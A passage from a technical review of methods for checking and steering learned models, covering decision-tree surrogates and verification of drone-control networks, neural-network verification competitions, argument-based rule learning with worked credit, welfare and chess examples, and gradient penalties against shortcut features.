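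For collisions, the simulation is better evidence about the networks than the proof is. A rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, and the true rate is below 0.3% given the margin. An overseer could conclude from this that the networks stay under the 1% limit, as long as the drones start in random positions, as in the test. The proof about the trees adds nothing to that conclusion. The trees are more useful for finding conditions that lead to a collision, which the overseer can then test on the networks.

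Simulation is poor at finding very rare failures, so a proof would be most valuable for those. But if a tree differs from its network on one decision in 48, a proof about the tree cannot rule out a network failure that happens once in a million episodes.

### Two hundred chances to disagree

The 97.9% fidelity is per decision, and an episode can last 200 steps. If disagreements were independent, a drone and its tree would have only about a 1.4% chance (0.979^200) of agreeing throughout a full-length episode, and would disagree 4.2 times on average. After the first disagreement, the drone may be in a different cell from the one in the model, and everything that follows can differ.

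Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit from this. A network and its tree behave identically until they first disagree, so

P(collision with the network) ≤ P(collision with the tree) + H × ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which they disagree. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal say themselves. For a team of five it would be higher still, because any of the drones could be the first to disagree with its tree.

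A useful limit would require far higher fidelity. If the trees account for 0.3% and the total must stay below 1%, H × ε can be at most 0.007. A single drone could then disagree with its tree at most once in about 28,600 decisions, and each drone in a team of five at most once in about 143,000. Even finding no disagreements in the 20,000 test decisions would not have been enough to show this, because that result would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate were one disagreement in 6,700.

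The limit is pessimistic because it treats every disagreement as a collision. In the drone study, 68% of disagreements occurred in crowded areas, but only 7% occurred when another drone was within two cells. This helps explain why the collision rates were so similar. However, these figures come from samples, and in another task the few disagreements could occur where they are most dangerous.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an example in which a small network controls a taxi that must complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. Before repair, the network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, yet it met the requirement with certainty. The repair raised this share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to zero. The score includes states that the taxi never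 reaches. Although this score measures agreement with optimal actions rather than with another network, fidelity has the same weakness, because a few wrong decisions on the taxi's route can matter more than thousands of correct ones elsewhere.

The drone study also makes a mistake in estimating the error in the movement patterns. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points altogether, and conclude that the total remains well below the 1% limit. But 1.68 points alone exceeds that limit, and adding the calculated collision probability of 0.41% gives 2.09%. Even with five drones, the 10 pairs would add 0.8 points to the calculated 0.3%, giving 1.1%.

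The figure of 0.08 may be too high for a single pair, because it appears to come from a test in which halving the data changed the whole team's collision probability by that amount. But the error could also be larger than the change observed in one test. Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect would raise the verified collision probability to about 0.8%. That would make the movement patterns safer to rely on, but would not close the gap between the trees and the networks.

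### Closing the gap

A safety property proved of the rules also holds for the network if the two match on every input, as the complete lists of *NN2Rules* do for tiny networks. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, achieve this for small circuits that answer questions about family trees and graphs of any finite size. Their program calculates an interval that must contain the circuit's output under each logical condition. For example, the output of a circuit that detects whether a person has a father is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if there is no father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if there is one. A negative output means "no", so the circuit computes exactly the rule "has a father". A second check proves that the extracted rule is equivalent to the intended one.

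The procedure succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary tasks. Good test results were easier to get than proofs. For the relation "is a sister of", six of ten circuits made no errors on the validation and test data, but only one passed the proof. The circuits have at most 12 hidden units in their shared core and need special training, so the method cannot help with a network already in use.

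A safety property proved of an approximate surrogate can hold for the network too if the surrogate's error has a proven bound and the safety proof allows for that error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that uses this idea. In the benchmark, a set of linear formulas approximates a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Verification tools try to prove that, for every input in a region, the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the linear approximation. If a second proof showed that the aircraft stays on the taxiway under the linear formulas, whatever errors occur within that margin, the result would also hold for the network. The camera images come from an image generator inside the network, so the guarantee would cover only images that this generator can produce.

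Something similar should work for networks that choose among a few actions. Wherever nobody has proved that the tree and the network agree, the model could allow every action. If the property still holds for this model, it holds for the network. The more of these cases there are, the more likely the check is to fail even when the network is safe.

The simplest solution is to use the tree instead of the network. The tree is then a replacement in Zhou's sense, and a proof about it covers the system in use if the model of its surroundings is right. The tree can perform somewhat worse than the network. In a simulated running task, VIPER's tree scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. That tree had 9,757 nodes, so a program could easily check it, but nobody could read it without heavy pruning. This solution doesn't work for language models, because no tree could replace one.

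### How far direct verification reaches

The remaining option is to verify the network itself. If the environment has few enough states, a program can compute the network's action in every reachable state and pass the resulting model to a model checker. Gross did this for the taxi, in models with up to 16,496 states. The method requires networks whose actions depend only on the current state. The drones' networks were trained with a method for networks with memory, and memory would make the number of states much larger.

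Other tools calculate what a network can output over a whole range of inputs. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

a = ReLU(2x − 1), b = ReLU(x), output = a − b

Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a first estimate puts the output between −1 and 1, which is too wide to show whether the requirement holds. The tool then splits the range of x in half. For x up to 0.5, a is 0 and the output is at most 0. For x from 0.5 to 1, a is at most 1 and b is at least 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. The requirement therefore holds for the whole range. The best tools use much tighter estimates and run thousands of such splits in parallel, but hard cases can still need too many splits.

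The tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. It had settled 2,575 the year before, but on fewer benchmarks, so the increase doesn't measure progress. A deliberately simple tool settled 46% of the problems in 2026, so some of them are easy.

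| Networks | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice given to pilots |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image never change its label |
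| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels, or to all of them, never change the label |

Direct verification is therefore no longer limited to toy networks, but a network's size is a poor guide to what a tool has proved about it. Most image benchmarks concern small changes to one picture at a time. The sentence classifiers come closest to the oversight of language models, but their inputs are lists of 30 numbers that a language model has computed from the text. The proof does not cover that language model or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the verified box.

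Verification can still take too long even when networks are trained to be easy to verify. In a test of six image classifiers trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. For one of the networks, it failed to finish in time on 14% of problems.

Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. If a tool also produced a proof, a separate program could check its result, but Ladner and colleagues describe making such proofs compulsory as a longer-term goal.

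### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

AI systems can now write very large proofs that a computer checks step by step, so the labour of writing proofs is a much weaker objection to verification than it used to be. They can also write verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, and the organizers recorded no incorrect results.

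If a tree and a network disagree, however, no amount of work can prove that they agree, and an overseer needs a better tree or a proof about the network. Somebody also has to state the right property. The drone study defines a collision as two drones occupying the same cell. If drones move at the same time, two neighbours could pass through each other by swapping cells, and this definition would not count that as a collision.

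Two of the study's other properties look identical, because one requires the drones to reach at least three targets and the other requires them to reach all three. Both apply to the same 200 steps, yet the model passed the first at a threshold of 70% and failed the second with 43.8%. Unless the formulas define success differently, one of these results must be wrong.

A correct property can also be too narrow. Gross took six taxi networks that completed two jobs with certainty and checked them on three jobs. Four succeeded every time, but the other two always failed on the third job, which the original property did not cover.

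For drones and taxis, the terms of a property at least correspond to numbers in the model. It is much harder to prove a property of a network that screens written requests to delete files. Nobody can prove "Never allow the deletion of somebody else's file" until someone has defined, for every text the network might receive, which file the text refers to and who owns it.

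## How does an expert's argument about one case guide a rule learner?

Experts often find it hard to write a formal property, which has to cover every case, but explaining one case is usually easier. A doctor who cannot list all the conditions under which an infection kills may still be able to say why it killed a particular patient. Argument-based machine learning (ABML) uses such explanations to guide a program that learns rules. *Argument based machine learning* (Možina, Žabkar and Bratko, 2007) presented the method, and Možina's doctoral thesis, *Argumentirano strojno učenje* (2009), gives a fuller account.

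### Because and despite

An argument in ABML takes one of two forms:

class because reasons

class despite reasons

The class is the correct answer for the case. "Because" introduces features that support it, and "despite" introduces features that count against it. The expert doesn't have to claim that the reasons hold for any other case. A reason can be exact, such as "age over 45", or vague, such as "age is high". If it is vague, the program chooses the threshold.

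Možina's main example is a bank that has decided on five applications for credit:

| Customer | Regular job | Rich | Account | Hair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Bond | no | yes | negative | blond | approved |
| Mr Grey | no | no | positive | grey | refused |
| Miss White | yes | no | positive | blond | approved |
| Miss Silver | yes | yes | positive | blond | approved |
| Mrs Brown | yes | no | negative | brown | refused |

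An ordinary rule learner would approve everyone with blond hair and refuse everyone else, which fits all five decisions and makes no financial sense. Now an expert explains one of them: Miss White received credit because she has a regular job, and despite not being rich. A rule satisfies these arguments if it applies to Miss White, contains all the reasons of at least one "because" argument, and does not contain all the reasons of any "despite" argument. Four candidate rules for approving credit apply to her:

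| Rule | Customers it covers | Contains "regular job" | Leaves out "not rich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF blond | Bond, White, Silver | no | yes |
| IF not rich AND blond | White | no | no |
| IF not rich AND regular job | White, Brown | yes | no |
| IF blond AND regular job | White, Silver | yes | yes |

Only the last rule passes. (Možina describes all four as 100% accurate on these data, but the third also covers Mrs Brown, whom the bank refused.)

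The rule that passes still mentions hair colour, since a "because" argument adds a good reason to a rule but does not remove a bad one. To remove hair colour, the expert would have to notice that the program was using it, then add that Miss White received credit despite being blond.

### Growing a rule from a reason

The program that does this, ABCN2, extends an older rule learner called CN2. For Miss White it works as follows:

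1. It starts from the expert's reason, IF regular job. This covers White, Silver and Brown, and is right about two of them.
2. It adds one further condition that is true of Miss White: not rich, positive account or blond.
3. It drops any rule that contains all the reasons of a "despite" argument, here the rule with "not rich".
4. It scores the remaining rules, keeps the best few (usually five) along with the best few made up entirely of the expert's reasons, and goes back to step 2. When it runs out of candidates, it returns the best rule it has found.
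5. After finding rules for all the argued cases, it sets aside the cases they cover and learns the rest with ordinary CN2.

In this example, "regular job AND positive account" and "regular job AND blond" cover exactly the same two customers, so only another argument, not the data, could provide a reason to choose between them.

Because nobody has explained Mr Bond's approval, step 5 lets the program cover it with the rule IF blond, which also applies to Miss White. Možina's formal definition requires every derivation of her approval to use the expert's reasons, but ABCN2 guarantees only that at least one of the rules covering her does. To find out why the model approves Miss White, a reader therefore has to read all the rules that apply to her.

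Starting from an expert's reason also affects how much we can trust a rule's score. A program that tries thousands of rules will find some that fit by luck. In 300 artificial data sets, Možina's learner always found a rule that was right on every training case it covered, but the true success rates of these rules ranged from 50% to 100%. ABCN2 therefore lowers each rule's score according to how much searching it took to find the rule. In a study of infections in patients over 65, one rule predicted death from a low platelet count and immobility. It covered six patients who died and one who survived, a rate of 86%. The corrected estimate was 47% when the program found the rule by itself and 67% when it built the rule from a doctor's reason. The smaller correction is justified only if the reason did not come from the same data, which may not hold here because the doctor had treated these patients.

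### Which case to ask about

Nobody has time to explain thousands of cases. Možina (2018) adds in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* that experts cannot supply everything relevant in advance, and need to see some results first. ABML therefore runs in a loop:

1. The program learns rules and tests them by cross-validation, which means predicting each case with rules learned from other cases. The case with the largest average error is the critical example.
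2. The expert explains why this case has the class it has. If the expert doesn't know, the program picks another case.
3. Somebody translates the explanation into the attributes in the data, and adds a new attribute if the explanation mentions something the data lack.
4. The program learns again and looks for a counterexample. This is a case of a different class that the new rules predict worse than the old ones did, and to which they apply the expert's argument.
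5. The expert says what distinguishes the two cases and revises the argument. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the program finds no more counterexamples, and then the loop returns to step 1.

The loop resembles active learning, in which a program chooses cases for a person to label, except that the labels are already known and the person gives the reasons for them.

The case that the rules predict worst may be unusual, or its record may be wrong. In a test on 101 animals, the loop selected a sea snake that the data listed as not breathing. This helps find errors in the data, but where they are common, the expert could spend much of the time on them. The loop also ranks cases by the size of the prediction error and not by the harm it would do, so the expert may not get to a rare and dangerous mistake until later.

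### A benefit with known rules

On most real data nobody knows the true rules, so nobody can tell which ones a learner has missed. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, avoided this problem by using records that Trevor Bench-Capon had generated for an imaginary welfare benefit. It pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital, on six conditions:

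- The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- The applicant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
- The applicant is married to the patient.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than 3,000 in capital.
- The hospital is within a distance of 750 if the patient is an inpatient, and further away if the patient is an outpatient.

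Half of the 2,400 records met all six conditions. The other half included 200 records for each condition, built to fail it. Each record had 12 relevant attributes and 52 irrelevant ones. The experimenters, who did not know the conditions beforehand, trained the program on 70% of the records and tested it on the other 720.

Without arguments, the program learned six rules that were right on 99% of the test records. Four captured the conditions on capital, marriage and absence, and the minimum age of 60. A fifth refused people who had missed two particular years of contributions, one of ten possible pairs. The sixth refused everyone over 89, which is not a condition, and none of the rules covered distance.

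The way the records were made explains how rules with such gaps could score 99%. A record built to fail on distance had random results for the other five conditions. If each was a coin toss, only one such record in 32 failed on distance alone, or about six in the whole data set. A learner could ignore distance and lose almost no accuracy, but its rules would then pay nearly every applicant who failed only on distance. Every man between 60 and 65 in the training data also failed some other condition, so no program could have learned from these records that the pension age was higher for men.

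Možina and colleagues then ran the loop until it found no more critical examples. They count seven argued cases, but the steps they describe add up to six. Two rules about distance replaced the false rule about people over 89, with a threshold of 735 instead of 750. Accuracy rose to 99.8%, or one error in 720.

The learned rules for the contributions condition were still badly wrong after the arguments were added. If the years are numbered 1 to 5, the final rules refuse anyone who missed years 2 and 3; 2 and 4; 1, 3 and 4; 1, 3 and 5; or 1, 4 and 5. Anyone who missed two or more years should be refused, but these rules refuse only two of the ten possible pairs. Of the 26 ways to miss two or more years, the rules refused 8 before the arguments were added and 16 afterwards.

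The arguments probably caused part of this. The first person whose case was explained had missed years 1, 4 and 5, and the argument included all three. ABCN2 can add conditions to an argument but never removes any, so the resulting rule required three missed years where two are enough. The condition "at least two of the five years are missing" would have covered every case. CN2 cannot express such m-of-n conditions, so somebody would have had to add the number of missed years as an attribute. Možina and colleagues recommend attributes of this kind.

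They also tested how the two programs cope with wrong labels. For a given share of the training records, they replaced the label with a coin toss, which makes about half of those labels wrong:

| Labels replaced | Accuracy without arguments | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
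| 40% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

Arguments helped at every level of error, and most at 20%. But the experimenters had chosen the argued cases using clean data and kept their labels correct throughout. An expert working with real benefit decisions would have to run the loop on the faulty records. Možina and colleagues cite evidence that 20%, the level in the last row of the table, may be a low estimate of the share of wrongly decided cases in this kind of work.

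### A neural network on the same records

Bench-Capon trained neural networks on this data set in 1993. Možina and colleagues report that the most successful had a single hidden layer of 12 units, and that accuracy was very high. Bench-Capon also estimated how much each input influenced the network's output. Marriage to the patient scored highest, at 0.995, followed by absence from the UK at 0.984. All five contribution years were among the top eight inputs. Sex scored only 0.646, below two irrelevant attributes, and neither distance nor inpatient status appeared to matter.

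The network had an advantage on contributions because a unit can add up the five years, while a rule learner has to find the pairs one by one. On distance, the network seems to have had the same gap as the first set of rules, and the gap didn't show in its accuracy either. The influence scores don't quite prove this. A long journey counts in favour of an outpatient's spouse but against an inpatient's, so a measure based on one input at a time could fail to detect that a network used distance and patient status together correctly.

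Running the network on applicants who fail only the distance condition would settle the question. An expert's argument is useful for this even if no program learns from it. For example, "Refused because the hospital is too far away for an inpatient" identifies two inputs, distance and inpatient status, that a tester can vary while keeping everything else acceptable. Seven such explanations would give the tester seven small sets of test cases, which can expose a gap that a random sample of records would miss.

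### Bad bishops

A chess bishop moves diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one colour. Players call it bad when their own pawns stand on squares of that colour and restrict its movement. They largely agree on the concept but find it hard to define. Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, used ABML to turn the concept into rules for a chess-tutoring program.

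Two strong players judged the black bishop in 200 positions from real games and called it bad in 78 of them. The rule learner trained on 100 of the positions, described by about 100 features from the chess program Crafty, and was tested on the other 100. Without arguments, it produced four rules that were right on 72% of the test positions.

The first critical example was a bishop that the players considered not bad. They explained that the pawns did not seriously restrict its mobility. Crafty's own mobility feature also counted other pieces that stood in the way, so the experimenters wrote a new one that considered only pawns. The program then came back with a counterexample, a bishop with high mobility that the players had judged bad. They pointed to the number of pawns on the bishop's colour, some of them in the centre. This led to a second new feature, which adds up penalties for such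 pawns, and to a revised argument that mobility is high and the pawn penalty is low. The program filled in the thresholds:

IF mobility is at least 4 AND pawn penalty is at most 32 THEN the bishop is not bad

The rule covered 39 training positions and was right about all of them.

Not every explanation could be used. The players argued in favor of one bishop because it and the queen could together create serious threats against the enemy king. Turning that into a feature would have taken a great deal of work, so the program offered a different counterexample.

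After eight critical examples, seven arguments and five new features, the learned rules were right on 95% of the test positions. The players could judge each bishop, but the rules they wrote by hand for bad bishops were right on only 56% of the test positions, according to Možina. Answering "not bad" every time would have scored about 61%. This is the best evidence that experts explain single cases better than they state general rules, although it comes from one concept and two people. The same two people labelled the positions, supplied the arguments and co-wrote the study, so the 95% measures agreement with their own judgement.

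### Did the reasons help, or the new attributes?

Six of the tests in Možina's thesis compare rules before and after the arguments:

| Task | Source of the reasons | Argued cases | New attributes | Test cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal types | An encyclopedia | 2 | 0 | 30 | just over 90% | 100% |
| Welfare benefit | The research team | 7 | 0 | 720 | 99% | 99.8% |
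| Heart disease | Možina's general knowledge | 10 | 0 | 185 | 71% | 75% |
| Consumer credit | Existing expert rules | 5 | 1 | 38 | 76% | 89% |
| Company credit | Existing expert rules | 2 | 1 | 2,500 | 95% | 99.9% |
| Bad bishops | Two chess players | 7 | 5 | 100 | 72% | 95% |

Accuracy went up every time, but several of the test sets are tiny. The gain of 13 percentage points on consumer credit amounts to about five applicants. Možina says there are too few experiments for a valid statistical comparison, since each one takes an expert's time. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), a review of ways to learn from limited data, describes the method as perhaps less popular than the alternatives.

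The largest gains came with new attributes, which would help any learner. In the chess study, three programs that received the new attributes but no arguments also improved. ABCN2 still did better than all of them, but on 100 positions a lead of a few points could be due to chance.

The company credit example separates the two effects more clearly. The first argument introduced a new attribute, and the number of rules fell from 40 to 27. The second used only a count of late payments that was already in the data, yet it cut the rules from 27 to 6 and raised accuracy from 97% to 99.9%. An argument can therefore improve learning without adding an attribute. CN2 builds a rule one condition at a time and tends to pass over a condition that doesn't help by itself. "No late payments" helped only in combination with another condition, and the argument put it into the rule from the start. These arguments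 were unusually good, however, because they came from the rules that experts had already written for classifying such companies.

The other promised benefit is readable rules, and the evidence for it comes from three people. The two chess players found the final rules closer to their own understanding. In the infection study, the doctor could not say whether the rules learned with arguments were easier to understand than those learned without. Možina attributes this to the form of the arguments. The doctor gave 11 separate one-word or one-number reasons for a single patient's death, and a rule had to contain only one of them, so the arguments barely restricted the program. The arguments did improve the program's estimates of each patient's risk, but they hardly improved its accuracy.

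### What happens when the reasons are wrong?

To test whether bad arguments harm learning, Možina attached random arguments to 2, 5, 10 or 20 cases in each of 25 standard data sets. A case could have up to five arguments, each with up to five reasons. Accuracy hardly changed. When 20 cases had random arguments, it fell by two percentage points on two data sets and rose by two on another, and statistical tests showed no overall difference. Možina concludes that an expert's arguments are unlikely to do harm, because they should be better than random ones. The experiment did not cover experts who deliberately give false reasons.

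The conclusion is too strong even for honest experts. A person with a mistaken belief makes the same mistake in case after case, whereas random mistakes vary. Accuracy is also a poor way to detect this kind of harm. Suppose the bank's expert had said that Miss White received credit because she is blond. The program would have returned the rule IF blond, which is right about all five customers, and the false reason would have become the official explanation.

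The same result, that 20 bad arguments leave a model's performance almost unchanged, may also mean that the arguments have little influence on what the model does, since its other rules still decide most cases. An overseer who wants good reasons to govern a model's decisions should find this as worrying as it is reassuring.

Imperfect reasons can still be useful if they take little effort to collect. Možina also collected reasons automatically, without an expert, by counting how often Wikipedia sentences mention both a type of animal and a feature such as feathers. These reasons raised average accuracy on the animal data from 94.5% to 96.8%.

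### Adding argued rules to another model

All these experiments produce a set of rules, and someone responsible for a neural network usually has to keep the network. Možina's PILAR algorithm offers a connection. It takes any model that outputs probabilities and corrects it with rules, which can come from argued cases. The correction works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + weights of the rules that support the class − weights of the rules that oppose it

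PILAR starts every rule's weight at zero, and only rules that apply to a case affect its prediction. It finds the rule whose class the model most underestimates, on average, over the cases the rule covers, and raises that rule's weight. It repeats this until the model's average probabilities are at least as high as the rules' estimates. A rule whose estimate the model already meets keeps a weight of zero.

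PILAR shifts a model's probabilities, so it cannot guarantee that the model never breaks a rule. For example, the network that screens requests to delete files might have an argued rule, with a weight of 2, for refusing when the file belongs to somebody else. If the network gives "allow" a probability of 80%, the rule lowers it to 35% and the request is refused. If the network gives "allow" 99%, the rule lowers it only to 93% and the deletion goes ahead.

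Možina tested PILAR with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. Rules learned without arguments improved the model's probability estimates on 14 of 21 data sets and made them slightly worse on six. The biggest improvements were on artificial puzzles and tic-tac-toe, where the answer depends on combinations of inputs that logistic regression cannot represent. Neural networks can represent these combinations, so they may gain less from the rules. Only one test, on heart disease, used rules learned with arguments. Twenty arguments from Možina, who is not a cardiologist, raised accuracy from 72% to 73% and made one of the two other measures slightly worse.

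Možina points out that the heart-disease model did change its structure to reflect the arguments, and that doctors often prefer a model that matches their knowledge. That match could mislead overseers, because PILAR adds the rules on top of the original model without changing it. A reader could see familiar medical reasons while most of each answer still came from the original model. Changing what a network relies on would mean using the reasons during its training.

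### Arguing back

In ABML the expert explains the correct answer, and the program's reasons come up only indirectly, through counterexamples. In machine coaching, a later protocol developed by Loizos Michael, the program gives its answer together with the argument behind it. If the human coach disagrees, the coach replies with a counterargument, which the program adds as a new rule that overrides the one it contradicts. For example, the program might let someone delete a file because they own it. If the coach objects that a court has ordered the company to keep the file, the court order takes priority over ownership from then on.

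*Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, a position survey by Kakas and Michael (2020), illustrates the underlying logic with beans. A learner has found that beans from a certain bag are white, but that small ones are black and wrinkled ones are green. For a small, smooth bean, the more specific argument wins and the answer is black. For a bean that is both small and wrinkled, the arguments for black and green are equally specific, and neither is stronger. The learner can then present both, and either look for data that would decide between them or leave the choice to a person. Such a conflict can reveal a gap in the rules before anyone knows the right answer, whereas ABML's critical examples are known cases where the rules fail.

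The drawback is that the program relies more on the coach being right. ABCN2 starts from the expert's reason and checks the finished rule against the data, so it can repair a careless argument by adding conditions. A coach's rule takes effect simply because the coach gave it. If the coach forgets that court orders expire, the program will keep blocking the deletion of files whose orders have expired until somebody objects again.

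## Does teaching a neural network the expert's reasons change what it relies on?

In ABML, an expert's reason becomes part of a rule that anyone can read. A neural network has no such rules, so a reason can only affect it through its weights. Explanation-guided learning tries to do this by having a person mark which parts of an input should or should not count, then training the network on the marks as well as the labels. For example, a radiologist might mark the hospital's tag on a chest X-ray as irrelevant, because networks have used such tags to diagnose pneumonia. Researchers call a feature like the tag a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

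### A penalty for using the wrong feature

The best-known method comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It uses gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of squared gradients for the marked features) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

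The first and last terms are standard. The middle one penalises the network's sensitivity to any feature the expert marked as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues do not reward large gradients for relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Suppose a simple linear model screens requests to delete files:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Here x1 is 1 if the file belongs to somebody else, x2 is 1 if the request arrives at night, and both are otherwise 0. A score of 2 means "refuse" and 0 means "allow". In the training data, people asked to delete other people's files only at night and their own only by day, so x1 and x2 are always equal. The score is then (w1 + w2) × x1, and every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the data perfectly. The expert now marks the time of day as irrelevant. The gradient with respect to x2 is w2, so each example adds λ₁ × w2² to the total:

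| w1 | w2 | Training error | Penalty per example | Score for deleting another person's file by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4λ₁ | 0 (allow) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | λ₁ | 1 (undecided) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (refuse) |

Only the last pair has neither error nor penalty. But if the expert had marked ownership by mistake, training would have selected the first pair, still with perfect accuracy on the training data.

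Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without marks, a small network classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images correctly. With the squares marked, its test accuracy was about 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. In a simpler test with coloured images, marking about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) was enough to switch a network from one rule to another. Marking fifty was enough if every training batch included marked examples.

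These marks can express less than an argument in ABML. Ross and colleagues describe a model which learned that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia, because the patients with asthma in the data had received better care. A doctor would want asthma to raise the predicted risk, but the 2017 penalty can only teach the model to ignore it.

The expert also has to know about the shortcut. If nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks, each penalized for using the features that mattered most to the earlier ones, and letting an expert choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network in the series ignored the squares well enough to recover normal accuracy.

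### Zero gradient, large effect

A gradient describes only what happens very close to one input. Suppose a marked feature x takes only whole-number values in training, and the network's output contains the term

x − sin(2πx) / (2π)

The gradient of this term is 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number, yet the term rises by 1 each time x does. The penalty is therefore zero on all the training data, however heavily the network relies on the feature. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem in a small trained network and proves a version of it for another type of model. The penalty works reliably only if something else keeps the whole function smooth, and heavy smoothing also makes it harder for the network to learn from the relevant features.

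Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient found anywhere near a training example as the marked features vary. Calculating the true maximum is impractical, so they approximate it by random sampling, by a guided search, or with intervals like those that verification tools use. The table gives average accuracy over groups of test inputs, followed by accuracy on the worst group:

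| Test | No marks | 2017 penalty | Best robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9% / 22.4% | 92.2% / 85.4% | 97.0% / 94.7% |
| Film reviews with added decoys | 50.0% / 0.1% | 71.4% / 64.7% | 86.8% / 83.0% |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 82.0% / 51.7% | 72.5% / 63.0% | 87.3% / 78.2% |

On the skin photographs, the 2017 penalty improved accuracy on the worst-performing group but lowered average accuracy by more than nine points. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant regions.

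Even a good penalty is less effective when the shortcut predicts the labels better than the relevant features do. In the file example, ignoring the time of day did not worsen the model's fit to the labels because ownership was equally informative. If some ownership records were wrong, the model would fit the training labels better by keeping some weight on the time. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that, on synthetic data, penalties against shortcuts failed when the shortcut was highly correlated with the output or correlated with concepts nobody had listed.

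### Training on altered copies

The other main technique changes the marked parts of the input, keeps the label, and also trains on the altered copies. In the file example, a copy of each night-time refusal has x2 = 0 and still requires a score of 2. That forces w1 to be 2, and the original examples then force w2 to be 0. The copies lead to the same weights as the penalty, without any gradients.

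When many parts of the input are marked as irrelevant, it matters how the copies alter them. Heo and colleagues consider a case where D irrelevant features each equal the right answer exactly and one relevant feature equals it with some noise. If the copies add random noise to the irrelevant features, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of K / (K + D), where a larger K means a more precise feature. With K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features but only 0.01 for 990, because the model can average out the noise across the irrelevant features. An image's background can contain thousands of pixels. Replacing the whole background with a plain colour avoids this problem because it removes the shortcut from the copy completely.

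### A better explanation or a better decision?

An explanation of an image classifier is often a map that gives each pixel a score for its importance. If training rewards maps that highlight the right pixels, the maps may improve while the decisions stay the same. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by building a dataset in which they controlled the shortcut. Each image shows an item of clothing on a photographic background, and the network has to say which of ten kinds of item it is. They added one of three shortcuts:

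- A coloured square in the upper-left corner indicates the item.
- The subject of the background photograph indicates the item.
- A colour tint over the whole image indicates the item.

The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The marks were exact outlines of the items. Dembinsky and colleagues trained two kinds of network, a convolutional one and a vision transformer, and compared four additions to ordinary training, as well as all four together:

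- *Sufficiency* trains on copies that show only the item, against a plain background.
- *Uncertainty* trains on copies with the item covered up, for which the network should give all ten answers the same probability.
- *Invariance* penalises the share of the gradient map that lies outside the item.
- *Alignment* rewards similarity between the gradient map and the item's outline.

They measured accuracy on test images with a random shortcut, and foreground preference, which is accuracy on images of the item alone minus accuracy on images of the shortcut alone. A network that scored 70% on items alone and 90% on shortcuts alone would have a preference of −20 points.

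They also measured the explanations in two main ways, using six methods for producing the maps. Importance mass is the share of the map that lies on the item. A deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. It removes pixels in order of importance, starting once with the most important and once with the least, and computes

sum over steps i of (L − M) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

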